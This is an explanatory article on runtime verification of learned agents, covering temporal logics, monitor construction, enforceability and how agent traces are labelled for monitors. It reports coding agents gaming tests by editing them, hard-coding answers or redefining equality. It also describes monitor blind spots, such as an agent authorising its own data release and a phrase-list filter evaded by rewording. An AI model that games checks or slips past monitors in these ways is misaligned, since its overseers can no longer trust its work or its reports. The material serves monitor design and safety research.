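# Runtime monitors for detecting specification violations by learned agents

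## What a runtime monitor is and what it is asked to catch

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it works and reports when the system's behaviour breaks a stated condition. Engineers first built monitors for ordinary software and now also attach them to learned agents, such as robots, self-driving vehicles and assistants built on large language models (LLMs) that write code or operate other programs. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, describes a monitor for a machine-learned controller as software that observes the system and detects dangerous violations, given a carefully designed safety specification. Much of the difficulty in the field comes from what people leave out when they write that specification.

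An agent here is a trained system that chooses actions step by step, and its policy is the learned rule it uses to choose them. Suppose a coding agent's makers trained it by rewarding it whenever a program's tests passed. An online shop's function for calculating delivery dates gets them wrong around leap years, so a developer gives the agent the bug report and a copy of the code. The copy includes a folder of tests, which are short programs that call the function with particular dates and compare the results with the expected answers. The developer's one rule is that the agent must not edit anything in that folder.

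The agent reads the report, opens some files, runs the tests, sees one fail, changes some code, runs the tests again and submits its work. The trace is the ordered record of these observations and actions. The specification here is only the rule about the tests folder. It is much narrower than the intended behaviour, which is that the function should give the right date in every year.

A monitor reads the trace as it grows and returns a verdict after each step. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) allows three verdicts: true once the observations guarantee that the condition holds, false once they guarantee that it does not, and undecided while both remain possible. For the tests-folder rule, the verdict starts as undecided. It becomes permanently false if the agent edits the folder, and true only if the run ends without such an edit. On a server that never stops, a monitor with no other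 knowledge of the system could never confirm a rule of the form "never do X", so its verdict would stay undecided unless X happened.

### Three ways to fail at one bug

The agent can go wrong in quite different ways, and the tests do not separate them.

| What the agent does | Tests | Tests-folder rule | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the leap-year calculation | Pass | Kept | Met |
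| Rewrites the expected answers in the tests folder | Pass | Broken | Not met |
| Adds a lookup that returns the expected answer for each tested date | Pass | Kept | Not met |
| Corrects the calculation but overlooks that 2100 is not a leap year | Fail if a test covers 2100, otherwise pass | Kept | Not met |

Rewriting the expected answers is a specification violation. The lookup is reward hacking because it breaks no written rule but earns a high proxy reward (the measurable score that stands in for the goal) in a way that defeats the goal. Overlooking the year 2100 is an honest mistake.

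Coding agents cheat both by editing tests and by writing code that passes them without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. An agent that followed the instructions would fail, so every pass required cheating. GPT-5, a leading model of the time, passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software repositories. Some agents edited the tests although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote a special case for the tested input, changed the function's answer based on how often it had run, or redefined equality so that every comparison came out true. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits but not these other methods. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger case of special-casing, in which a supposed compiler was a 2,900-line hash table of memorised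 test inputs.

A monitor for the tests-folder rule may not notice any of this. In Bollig's notation, each step of a run is a set σ of basic facts that hold at that step, and an observer sees only σ ∩ AP, where AP is the set of facts visible to it. Suppose the only visible fact is "the agent edited the tests folder". Neither the honest repair nor the lookup edits that folder, so both reach the monitor as the same sequence of empty sets, and a deterministic monitor returns the same verdict for both. Making more facts visible would not help by itself. A monitor that saw every line of the lookup would still correctly return "satisfied" on the tests-folder rule. Lukina describes this as an inherent problem of monitors, which may fail to recognise things beyond their specification.

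How much the gap matters depends on the agent. On one of the altered task sets, Zhong and colleagues attributed more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder to edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 spread theirs over all four methods. A file rule that flags test edits would have caught most of the cheating in the first group and a smaller share in the second. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that, in training runs of a Qwen model, 3.69% of runs involved tampering with tests and 30% involved overfitting to the visible tests. The ratio is rough, because an automated reviewer assigned the labels and overfitting is a looser category than a hard-coded answer, but it suggests that the behaviour a file rule can detect is the rarer kind.

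A second rule could forbid hard-coding. Zhong and colleagues did something like this in their strictest prompt, which told agents to stop and report flawed tests and not to tailor the code to them. On one task set, that prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1%, from more than 85% under looser wording. So a written rule can change behaviour even when nothing enforces it. But a monitor enforcing this rule would have to distinguish tailored special cases from legitimate ones, which is much harder to do from a trace than checking which files were edited.

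Honest failure calls for no alarm, but it can look a lot like gaming. If no test covers the year 2100, the mistaken repair and the lookup both pass. *SWE-bench*-style benchmarks score agents on real software bugs, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites several studies in which wrong patches passed because the tests were too weak. Honest failure can also distort measurements of gaming. Zhao and colleagues define reward hacking as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible tests and on hidden tests that combine the same features. Weaker models showed larger gaps, as one would expect if part of the gap came from agents that tried to make the features work together and could not. The gap is therefore probably better read as an upper limit on gaming than as a count of it. *ImpossibleBench* avoids this problem because its tasks are designed so that honest effort cannot pass.

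### Monitoring beside testing and verification

Developers can also test an agent before releasing it. They can run it on a sample of tasks and inspect the results, or search for a starting situation in which it breaks a condition, which researchers call falsification. Both methods can find faults, but they reveal little about situations that nobody tried, and learned policies often behave poorly in situations unlike their training. The usual benchmarks for coding agents run tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* (2026) points out that a cheating agent controls that repository. The final state also does not show how the agent reached it, but a trace does.

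Formal verification is meant to give a much stronger guarantee. Its classic form, model checking, takes a mathematical model *S* of a system and a condition φ and checks whether *S* ⊨ φ, meaning that φ holds on every execution the model allows. The result is either a proof that covers runs nobody has seen or a counterexample.

Learned policies make this hard. The checker needs a tractable description of the policy, but the policy is a large neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) reports that many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. One family of methods computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the robot could reach, then checks that nothing unsafe lies inside it. This region overestimates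 the reachable states, and the error compounds with each step. These methods have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The checker also needs a model of the environment, and nobody has an accurate one for a kitchen or the web.

The most obvious obstacle with language models is the number of possible runs. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, put a model's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments). Any of these can come next at each step, so there are about 10⁵⁰ possible continuations of ten tokens. A coarser model that counts whole actions reduces this number, but the proof then holds only if the coarse model is faithful. Even so, the verified systems in their survey handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, and none of the 38 studies they reviewed showed model checking on software tasks that take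 hundreds of actions.

A monitor avoids the explosion because it follows only the run that is happening. The tests-folder monitor needs no information about the network that chose the edit. However, a monitor cannot establish anything about other runs, and even a thousand clean traces do not guarantee that the next will be clean. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats runtime verification as complementary assurance for systems that contain an LLM, not as a replacement for static proof. Static proof and monitoring can also be combined. Google's VeriGuard, which Dantas and colleagues describe, verifies a set of behavioural rules in advance and then uses those rules as the monitor, so the proof covers a small program rather than the network.

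### Watching, predicting and intervening

Papers use "runtime monitoring" for systems with different functions. Dantas and colleagues separate systems that report a violation from those that intervene. Of the eight studies in their sample that worked at run time, seven used systems that intervened, though they later found that the sample had missed at least ten eligible studies. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish retrospective monitors, which use only what has happened so far, from predictive monitors, which also forecast what the system will do next.

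With the coding agent, a retrospective monitor raises an alarm when an edit to the tests folder appears in the trace. A predictive monitor might raise it some steps earlier, when the agent opens the file of expected answers, because agents that opened this file in past runs often went on to change it. A shield, which is a monitor that also replaces or forbids actions, would stop the edit from reaching the disk. A predictive monitor can raise an alarm on a run that would have stayed within the rule. A shield changes the run, so the agent's operators never learn what it would have done next.

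The same monitor can check a trace live or read stored logs afterwards. An audit of stored logs cannot prevent the harm it finds, but it does allow fair comparison. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs so that different monitors and specifications faced identical behaviour, because a live agent varies from run to run and may adapt. The paper's central finding was that a monitor's usefulness depends as much on what the recording includes as on how expressive the specification language is. If the shop's log keeps the agent's commands but not the resulting file changes, the monitor will miss a script called `cleanup.sh` that rewrites a test, whether it reads the log live or a month later.

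### Two origins

Runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu built early tools at NASA's Ames Research Center that checked Java programs by analysing single executions. Engineers often write the conditions to be checked in temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events. A typical condition is that a program working through a list must check whether another item exists before requesting one. Any gap between a condition and its purpose was an ordinary oversight, and because nobody had optimised the programs to satisfy the condition, nothing pushed them towards that gap.

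Reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward and so pushes it towards exploiting flaws in that reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to their reappearance. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the race.

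DeepMind (2020) explains the boat as a case of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for progress toward a goal. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning that each one equals the change in some fixed measure of position. A full circle then adds no reward, ignoring any discount on later rewards. The boat's targets gave reward again on every lap, so their rewards were not potential-based.

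A monitor with the condition "never travel the wrong way for more than ten seconds" could have flagged the boat, but nobody had a reason to write that condition until they had seen what the boat did in the lagoon. Agents still cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark of how often they do, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

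### Counting a monitor's errors

Three ratios describe how well a monitor does. Suppose the shop runs its coding agent 1,000 times, and a monitor that reads only the agent's commands flags the runs that seem to have edited the tests folder. The counts are invented, but the violation rate is close to the one the Qwen Team found for test tampering.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edited the tests folder | 32 | 8 | 40 |
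| Agent did not | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Recall, the share of real violations that the monitor flags, is 32/40, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of acceptable runs that it flags, is 48/960, or 5%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 32/80, or 40%. Most alarms are false despite the low false-positive rate because acceptable runs far outnumber violations. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were violations instead of 40, with the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would fall to about 14%.

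In the coding literature, "false positive" can mean a wrong solution that passes the tests, which is how the Qwen Team uses it. In runtime monitoring, that is a miss, and "false positive" means a false alarm.

All three ratios also depend on what counts as a real violation. Suppose that 300 of the 960 runs that left the folder alone had hard-coded the expected answers, and that the monitor flagged none of them. Its recall is still 80% against the written rule, but only about 9% (32 of 340 runs) against the intended behaviour, counting only these two kinds of cheating.

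## Turning a written condition into a program that checks it

A monitor for the tests-folder rule only has to check the location of each edit. A monitor for a rule about the order of events also needs memory. Suppose the shop's developer also lets the coding agent clear old records out of the order database, provided it deletes nothing before a person has approved. The monitor then has to remember whether approval has come, and somebody has to decide what it should report while there has been neither an approval nor a deletion. In runtime verification, engineers usually write such a rule as a formula and let a tool generate the monitor from it, rather than programming each rule by hand.

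### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for the verification of programs in 1977, and it is still the standard language for conditions that a monitor will check. It treats a trace as an infinite sequence w = a₀a₁a₂…, where aᵢ is the set of basic facts that hold at step i. Those facts have to be right: if a script that deletes records reaches the monitor labelled as a read, a correct monitor will return a wrong verdict. The grammar is short:

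φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here p is a basic fact such as "the agent deletes a record", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The two operators for time are X (next) and U (until). Writing w, i ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step i of w", their meanings are:

- w, i ⊨ X φ if w, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- w, i ⊨ φ U ψ if there is a step k ≥ i at which ψ holds, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.

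Two abbreviations cover most everyday rules. F φ ("eventually φ") stands for true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") stands for ¬F ¬φ. "And" (∧) and "if … then" (→) are defined from ¬ and ∨ in the usual way.

| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| X submit | The agent submits its work at the next step |
| F submit | The agent submits its work now or later |
| G ¬edit | The agent never edits the tests folder |
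| ¬delete U approve | Approval comes at some point, and the agent deletes nothing before it |
| G (request → F answer) | Every request eventually gets an answer |

The fourth formula, the obvious translation of "no deletion before approval", is stricter than the English because U requires approval to happen eventually. An agent that reads records forever and never gets approval has deleted nothing, yet its trace violates the formula. The weaker operator W, where φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, drops that requirement. The developer's sentence does not specify which operator was meant, or whether approval and deletion may happen in the same step. Both formulas allow this, since they restrict only the steps before approval.

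### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, and a monitor only ever has a finite one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, make the three verdicts precise by considering every way the trace could go on. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- violated, if uσ breaks φ for every infinite continuation σ;
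- satisfied, if uσ meets φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- undecided, otherwise.

Any sequence of events counts as a continuation, however unlikely the agent is to produce it, because the monitor has no model of the agent. A trace is a bad prefix if every continuation violates the formula, and a good prefix if every continuation satisfies it. Any extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix, and the same holds for good prefixes, so a final verdict never changes. The monitor raises the alarm at the first event after which no continuation can satisfy the formula.

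Bauer and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that has the same form as the shop's: a C++ program should not start a thread until it has finished initialising its global objects, written ¬spawn U init. They argue that two truth values would mislead here, because before either event, a monitor limited to true and false must report either a violation that has not happened or a success that the next event may overturn.

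While a run may still continue, the U and W versions of the deletion rule produce the same monitor. Both are violated once a deletion comes first, satisfied once approval comes first, and undecided until then, so neither can raise an alarm just because approval is taking too long. If the run is known to have ended without approval or deletion, the U version is violated and the W version is satisfied.

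### Compiling the formula into an automaton

The definition quantifies over infinitely many continuations, so a program cannot apply it directly. Bauer and colleagues reduce it to a finite table. Their tool first builds two automata, one that accepts the infinite traces satisfying φ and one that accepts those satisfying ¬φ. Each is a Büchi automaton, which has a finite set of states with transitions between them and accepts an infinite trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading the trace.

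The tool then marks a state as live if the automaton could accept some infinite trace starting from it. If the automaton for φ cannot be in a live state after reading the events in u, no continuation satisfies φ and the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for ¬φ cannot be in a live state, every continuation satisfies φ and the verdict is "satisfied". If both can still be in live states, the question is open. Finally, the tool makes both automata deterministic, combines them into one machine that runs them side by side, and merges states that behave alike.

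For ¬delete U approve, the combined machine has four states, which merging reduces to three:

| Current verdict | Neither event | Approve | Delete without approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | Satisfied | Violated |
| Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Running this monitor takes one table lookup per event, but building it can take far more computation. Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making the result deterministic can do so again, so a formula of length n may need on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states. Some formulas require a doubly exponential number of states in any deterministic monitor, so a better algorithm for building one would not remove the problem. Bauer and colleagues avoid the second increase in their implementation by keeping the nondeterministic automata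 and tracking the set of states each could be in during the run. This growth matters little for rules as short as the shop's.

### Rewriting the formula at each step

The other construction needs no automaton. After each event the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. This is called progression, and Kosaian, Wang and Sloan (2025), in *Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic Formula Progression*, describe it as stepping through a trace and partially evaluating the formula at each step. For LTL the rules follow from the meanings of the operators:

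- A basic fact becomes true if it holds in the current event and false if it does not.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are φ and ψ rewritten with the same event.
- For ¬ and ∨, the monitor rewrites the parts and leaves the operator in place.

Take the deletion rule and the event "read". The fact "approve" becomes false and ¬delete becomes true, which gives false ∨ (true ∧ (¬delete U approve)). This simplifies to the formula the monitor started with. Here are two short traces in full:

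| Trace | Event | Formula that remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, approve, delete | (start) | ¬delete U approve | Undecided |
| | read | ¬delete U approve | Undecided |
| | approve | true | Satisfied |
| | delete | true | Satisfied |
| read, delete | (start) | ¬delete U approve | Undecided |
| | read | ¬delete U approve | Undecided |
| | delete | false | Violated |

In the first trace, the deletion does not affect the verdict because the approval has already satisfied the rule. In the second, "approve" and ¬delete both become false, so the rule is violated and no later event can change that.

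Progression avoids building an automaton in advance, and the remaining formula shows an operator which obligations are outstanding. But simplifying a formula does not always reveal that nothing can satisfy it. Suppose two managers contribute contradictory rules, F approve ∧ G ¬approve. Each "read" leaves this formula unchanged, so a simple progression monitor stays undecided until an approval arrives. The automaton construction finds no live state for this formula and returns "violated" before the first event. A progression monitor can match it by testing at every step whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable, but that test can also require a lot of computation.

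The algorithms are also easy to get slightly wrong. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) used a proof assistant to check progression and its correctness theorems for a version of LTL with time bounds, and found and fixed several errors and gaps in the published source material. The definitions can be exported as runnable code, which developers can use as a reference for testing faster monitors.

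### Conditions that no finite trace can settle

A property is a safety property if every violation of it can be detected after finitely many steps. The standard example is G ¬edit, which a single edit violates. F submit is a co-safety property, meaning that whenever it is satisfied, finitely many steps are enough to confirm it. It is also a liveness property, because no finite trace can refute it, since a submission may still come.

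No finite trace can confirm or refute the rule G (request → F answer), which requires every request to be answered eventually. Even after a customer's request has waited for a year, the rule holds if the agent answers everything outstanding and no more requests arrive, and fails if one more request arrives and is never answered. Both continuations are possible after any finite trace, so the verdict is "undecided" after every event. Bauer and colleagues use the term "ugly prefix" for a finite trace that no further events can extend to a final verdict. Every finite trace, including the empty one, is an ugly prefix for this rule.

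A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a final verdict always remains possible. This class is larger than safety and co-safety together. For example, Bollig classifies F p ∨ G r, which belongs to neither class but is monitorable because p could still occur at any point and satisfy the formula. Monitorability does not guarantee that a particular run will ever produce a verdict.

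The progression monitor's formula still shows whether a request is waiting for an answer. After "request" the formula is F answer ∧ G (request → F answer), and after "answer" the monitor drops the first F answer. Some monitors report this difference by splitting "undecided" into "presumably violated" while a request is waiting and "presumably satisfied" while none is. Operators have to treat both verdicts as provisional.

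A deadline solves the problem more thoroughly. Mission-time LTL attaches a range of steps to each operator, so F[0,3] answer means "an answer now or within the next three steps". *Theory MLTL_Formula_Progression*, a machine-checked work by Kosaian and colleagues, sets out the progression rule, which shortens the deadline by one at each step. If a request arrives and no answer follows, F[0,3] answer becomes F[0,2] answer, then F[0,1] answer, then F[0,0] answer, and one more step without an answer makes it false. The rule G (request → F[0,3] answer) is therefore a safety property.

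The three-step limit is also a different rule, because an agent that answers on the fourth step breaks it but satisfies the original. Somebody had to choose the number three. If the shop wants to keep customers from giving up, the right number depends on how long they will wait, but the monitor will enforce whatever number the developer wrote.

### What a monitor that can only halt can enforce

Detecting a violation is easier than preventing one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) concluded that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees just the steps of the current run and its only power is to stop the system when the next step would break the policy.

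A monitor that observes only a single run can check only policies that each run passes or fails by itself. This excludes some familiar security requirements. For example, whether the agent's public replies leak a customer's address depends on what it would have replied if the address had been different, and no single run contains that information. The monitor also has no access to future steps, so it must reject a partial run that is unacceptable as it stands, even if a later step could correct it, because the system might stop before that step. Finally, any rejection must come after finitely many steps. If a policy meets all these conditions, every violation of it has a bad prefix, which is the definition of a safety property.

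For the shop, the result means that a halting monitor can guarantee U, that no deletion happens without earlier approval, but not W, that approval comes, because stopping the agent does not make a manager give approval.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce some safety properties either. Schneider notes that "nobody is denied a resource for ever" becomes a safety property once it has a maximum waiting time, just as the request rule does. But halting the agent before the deadline does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing and the request stays unanswered. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as some shields do, can enforce some conditions that are not safety properties.

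A halting monitor can still protect against a leak indirectly, by enforcing a stricter rule that implies the intended one. Schneider's example is a two-state automaton that forbids sending any message after reading a file. This stops the system from sending out what it read, but it also blocks harmless messages. A monitor that permits no runs at all enforces every safety property, so developers have to weigh strictness against the work it prevents, and the logic doesn't determine how. Several halting monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so a developer can write one small monitor per rule.

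### Partial monitors

Tools often reject a formula that is not monitorable, because its monitor may run forever with no chance of reaching a final verdict. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, think this rejects too many formulas. They add a fourth verdict, "give up", which the monitor returns as soon as no future event could lead to "satisfied" or "violated". Adding this verdict takes little computation once the automaton exists. The tool searches from each undecided state for a path to "satisfied" or "violated", and relabels the states with no such path as "give up".

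The examples come from a simulated rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material. For the rule "always, eventually inspect tank 1", the monitor has a single state, which the search relabels "give up", so the monitor can never reach a verdict. A second rule says that radiation readings may stay low until one is high or medium. After a high reading the rover must eventually go to decontamination, and after a medium one it must keep inspecting tanks forever. The medium case makes the whole formula non-monitorable, but a partial monitor is still useful. It confirms the rule if a high reading is followed by a move to decontamination, reports a violation if the first reading other than "low" is neither high nor medium, and gives up only after a medium reading. On a small onboard computer, giving up also frees memory and processing time for other tasks.

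In *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) explain why this works in general. For any property P, the intersection of all safety properties that contain P (those satisfied by every trace that satisfies P) is the closest safety property to P from above. They call it the safety completion of P and prove that a finite trace is a bad prefix for P exactly when it is a bad prefix for the completion. A monitor for the completion therefore catches every violation of P that any monitor could catch. A matching construction from below preserves every "satisfied" verdict.

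In the shop, the developer might combine both rules into (¬delete W approve) ∧ G (request → F answer). The safety completion of this formula is the deletion rule alone. A partial monitor would report a premature deletion as a violation, remain undecided while approval was pending, and stop without a verdict once approval came, since only the request rule would be left. Writing two separate rules would have achieved the same thing with less theory. The method is more useful for formulas like the rover's, where events determine which part applies and the author may not notice that one branch can't be monitored. That branch still needs a deadline or some other rewriting.

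### Margins instead of yes or no

For a robot that must keep its distance from people, "satisfied" hides the difference between a comfortable run and a near miss. Signal temporal logic (STL), which *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) credits to Maler and Nickovic in 2004, replaces basic facts with comparisons on measured quantities and gives the temporal operators time intervals. It also has a graded reading, in which each formula receives a number, its margin:

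- A comparison written as h(x) ≥ 0 has the margin h(x).
- ¬φ has the margin of φ with its sign reversed.
- φ ∧ ψ has the smaller of the two margins, and φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- "Always φ" over an interval has the smallest margin that φ takes in it, and "eventually φ" the largest.

Suppose the rule is "distance always above 5 metres", so h is the distance minus 5, and the sensor returns 12, 8, 5.5 and 6.

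| Reading (metres) | 12 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance minus 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Margin of the rule so far | 7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The margin is 0.5, set by the closest approach. The signal satisfies the formula if the margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative, while a margin of zero is inconclusive by itself. If the rule covers only these four readings, the verdict is final. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) consider only formulas with bounded intervals because a signal of known finite length always decides them. If the rule covers a longer drive, 0.5 is only an upper limit, because a later reading of 4.2 would lower the margin to −0.8 and no reading after that could raise it.

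Fainekos and Pappas interpret the margin as a distance from violation. Any signal that stays within that distance of the observed one also satisfies the formula. This makes the margin useful when sensors are imperfect. If the robot's range finder is accurate to 0.3 metres, the true distances also satisfied the rule. If it is accurate only to 1 metre, the robot may have come within 5 metres without the monitor detecting it. Lindemann and colleagues use the margin for forecasting and bound the forecast's error with a statistical method called conformal prediction.

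The smallest value in an interval does not show how long it lasted. A robot that spends one second at 5.5 metres has the same margin as one that stays there for an hour. More generally, *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) points out that STL cannot express the total time for which a condition holds within an interval, and adds an operator that counts the steps where it holds and compares the count with a threshold. A rule such as "within 6 metres of a person for at most ten seconds in any minute" needs this operator. Margins are also hard to interpret when a formula mixes metres with degrees or seconds, unless someone chooses a common scale. A rule about approvals and deletions has no obvious distance to measure. This is probably why work on language-model agents has mostly kept to discrete verdicts.

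### The same record, within the hour

The formula ¬delete U approve is too weak a rule for a real database. Once a manager approves deleting one test order, the verdict is permanently "satisfied", and the agent can then delete the whole customer table without violating the formula. The basic facts of LTL contain no data, so "approve" cannot refer to a particular record.

First-order temporal logic adds variables. The rule becomes "for every record r, whenever the agent deletes r, someone approved r earlier", or G ∀r (delete(r) → P approve(r)), where P means "at some point in the past". The monitor keeps a list of approved records and looks up r at each deletion. A metric logic adds time windows, so the rule can require approval within, say, the past 24 hours. The monitor must then also store the time of each approval. Because the condition on each deletion refers only to the past, the monitor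 can decide whether it holds as soon as the deletion happens.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows what variables and time windows each contribute. Its main test case is a simulated language-model agent that organises medical evacuations. One rule allows a casualty's record to go to a partner only if someone has authorised the release of that record to that partner within a set time window. Another requires a flight for an urgent casualty to launch within an hour of the casualty report. The researchers wrote a monitor for these and similar rules, ran it on 18 recorded missions, half of them attacks, and found violations at six points. They then ran two existing monitoring engines on the same missions. MonPoly, whose language has both variables and time windows, flagged the same six points.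 DejaVu, which in its basic form has variables but no time windows, flagged five. It missed a late launch that had every clearance and broke the rule only on elapsed time.

DejaVu correctly checked the rule it received, but that rule could not include time limits. An operator who saw only its output could not have told that a condition was missing. The agreement with MonPoly is good evidence that the researchers' monitor evaluates their formulas correctly, but weaker evidence that the formulas express the right conditions. For instance, the one-hour rule constrains only launches, so an aircraft that never takes off does not break it, even though this does not help the casualty. A forward-looking deadline ("launch within 60 minutes of the report") would catch that case.

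"The same object" was also harder to program than it sounds. The monitor looked up the authorisation by the destination's security domain when the agent opened a data channel, but by the partner's name when the agent sent a record directly. The hand-written attack that opened a channel contained no authorisation, so both lookups failed as they should and did not reveal the mismatch. Randomly generated missions revealed it when the monitor refused all 33 legitimate missions in which someone had granted the authorisation before the agent opened a channel.

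A second defect was in the rule itself. The agent had a tool for granting authorisations, so it could authorise its own release and then carry it out without violating the temporal rule. The shop's rule has the same defect as long as anyone can issue approve(r). Kekatos and colleagues fixed theirs by recording who performed each action and accepting authorisations only from someone other than the agent.

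Even this richer language cannot express some conditions. Whether a casualty's record could reach a forbidden server may depend on a chain of open channels of any length, and Kekatos and colleagues prove that no single formula of MonPoly's logic expresses this for networks of every size. For a small network of bounded size, an engineer could write out the possible chains. The researchers instead built a separate monitor for location and another that searches free text for signs of protected content. With the temporal rules alone, seven of the nine attacks succeeded, partly because the monitor had no information about which records were protected. None succeeded with all three monitors and a strict setting that also blocked suspected violations. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules. Their text monitor also matches only a fixed list of phrases, so an attacker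 could get past it by rewording a record.

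## Turning an agent's behaviour into events a monitor can read

The rule ¬delete U approve uses two facts, "delete" and "approve". The shop's coding agent leaves a record of shell commands, database queries, messages and program output, but no line is marked with either fact. A component called the labelling function has to read the record and determine which facts hold at each step.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, define a labelling function as a map L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P, where I is the set of inputs the agent can receive, O is the set of outputs it can produce, and P is the set of basic facts that a formula can mention. L takes the whole history up to the present step and returns the facts that hold now. For the shop, some steps might look like this:

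| Step in the record | Facts that hold |
|---|---|
| `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE year < 2019` | None |
| Agent to manager: "May I delete order 4417?" | None |
| Manager: "Yes, go ahead" | approve |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 4417` | delete |
| `python tidy_up.py` | delete, if the script deletes records |

A search for the word DELETE is enough to identify the event in the fourth row. The manager's reply is harder to label, because "Yes, go ahead" counts as approval only if the message before it asked for approval. For the last row, the labelling function needs the contents of the script or the database's log. Monitors for ordinary programs rarely have this problem, because engineers can insert a line of code that emits a "delete" event whenever the deletion function runs.

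If an agent acts only through tools with fixed names and arguments, ordinary code can do most of the labelling. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) take this approach in *AgentLTL*. They write procedural rules in a temporal logic over an agent's trace and compute a compliance score without an LLM judge (a language model prompted to read and assess the trace).

Robots and vehicles need a labelling function too. The rule "always stop at red lights" is G (red_light → stop). In a car, "red_light" would come from a classifier run on camera images, and "stop" would be true when the measured speed is below a threshold. Whether a car creeping forward at 0.2 metres per second counts as stopped depends on that threshold. The formula doesn't include it, so whoever sets it is writing part of the specification.

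The labelling function also determines when a fact becomes true. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents AgenticRV, software that connects agents to different kinds of monitors. One of its test agents responds to computer incidents and needs approval and a recent checkpoint before it repairs anything. "Approval" becomes true only when the approval step succeeds, but "remediation" becomes true as soon as the agent attempts a repair, because a monitor that waited for the repair to finish could not prevent it. If the agent only says that somebody has approved, no fact changes.

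### What the monitor's view must preserve

AgenticRV applies two functions to each event in the raw record before it reaches a monitor. A projection selects the fields that a particular monitor may read, and an abstraction turns those fields into the monitor's input, such as a set of true facts. Either function can discard the whole event. Discarding data leaves out what a monitor doesn't need, such as customers' addresses when it checks the order of approvals, and reduces processing time.

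Ferrando gives an exact condition for when such a view retains enough. Let obs(τ) be the sequence that reaches the monitor when the full trace is τ, let b(τ) be the correct answer for τ, and let H be the set of traces that can occur in the deployment. The view is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′).

The view is sufficient if the condition has the same answer on any two traces that look the same to the monitor. An exact monitor that uses only this view exists if and only if the view is sufficient. If such a monitor exists, the view must be sufficient, because a monitor that computes its answer from the view gives equal answers to equal views. Conversely, if the view is sufficient, the monitor can answer each view with b(τ) for any trace τ that produces it, since all such traces have the same answer. The proof does not supply an efficient monitor, but it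 implies that a more expressive logic or a larger model cannot make up for a view that lacks the necessary information.

Whether a view is sufficient depends on the question. A view that contains only edits to the tests folder is sufficient for checking the tests-folder rule but not the intended behaviour, because the genuine leap-year repair and the lookup look identical in it.

Discarding a single field can break the condition. Suppose an agent works on incidents A and B, and may send a report on an incident only after somebody has approved a report on that same incident.

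| Full trace | View without the task identifier | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| approve(A), report(A) | approve, report | Allowed |
| approve(A), report(B) | approve, report | Violated |

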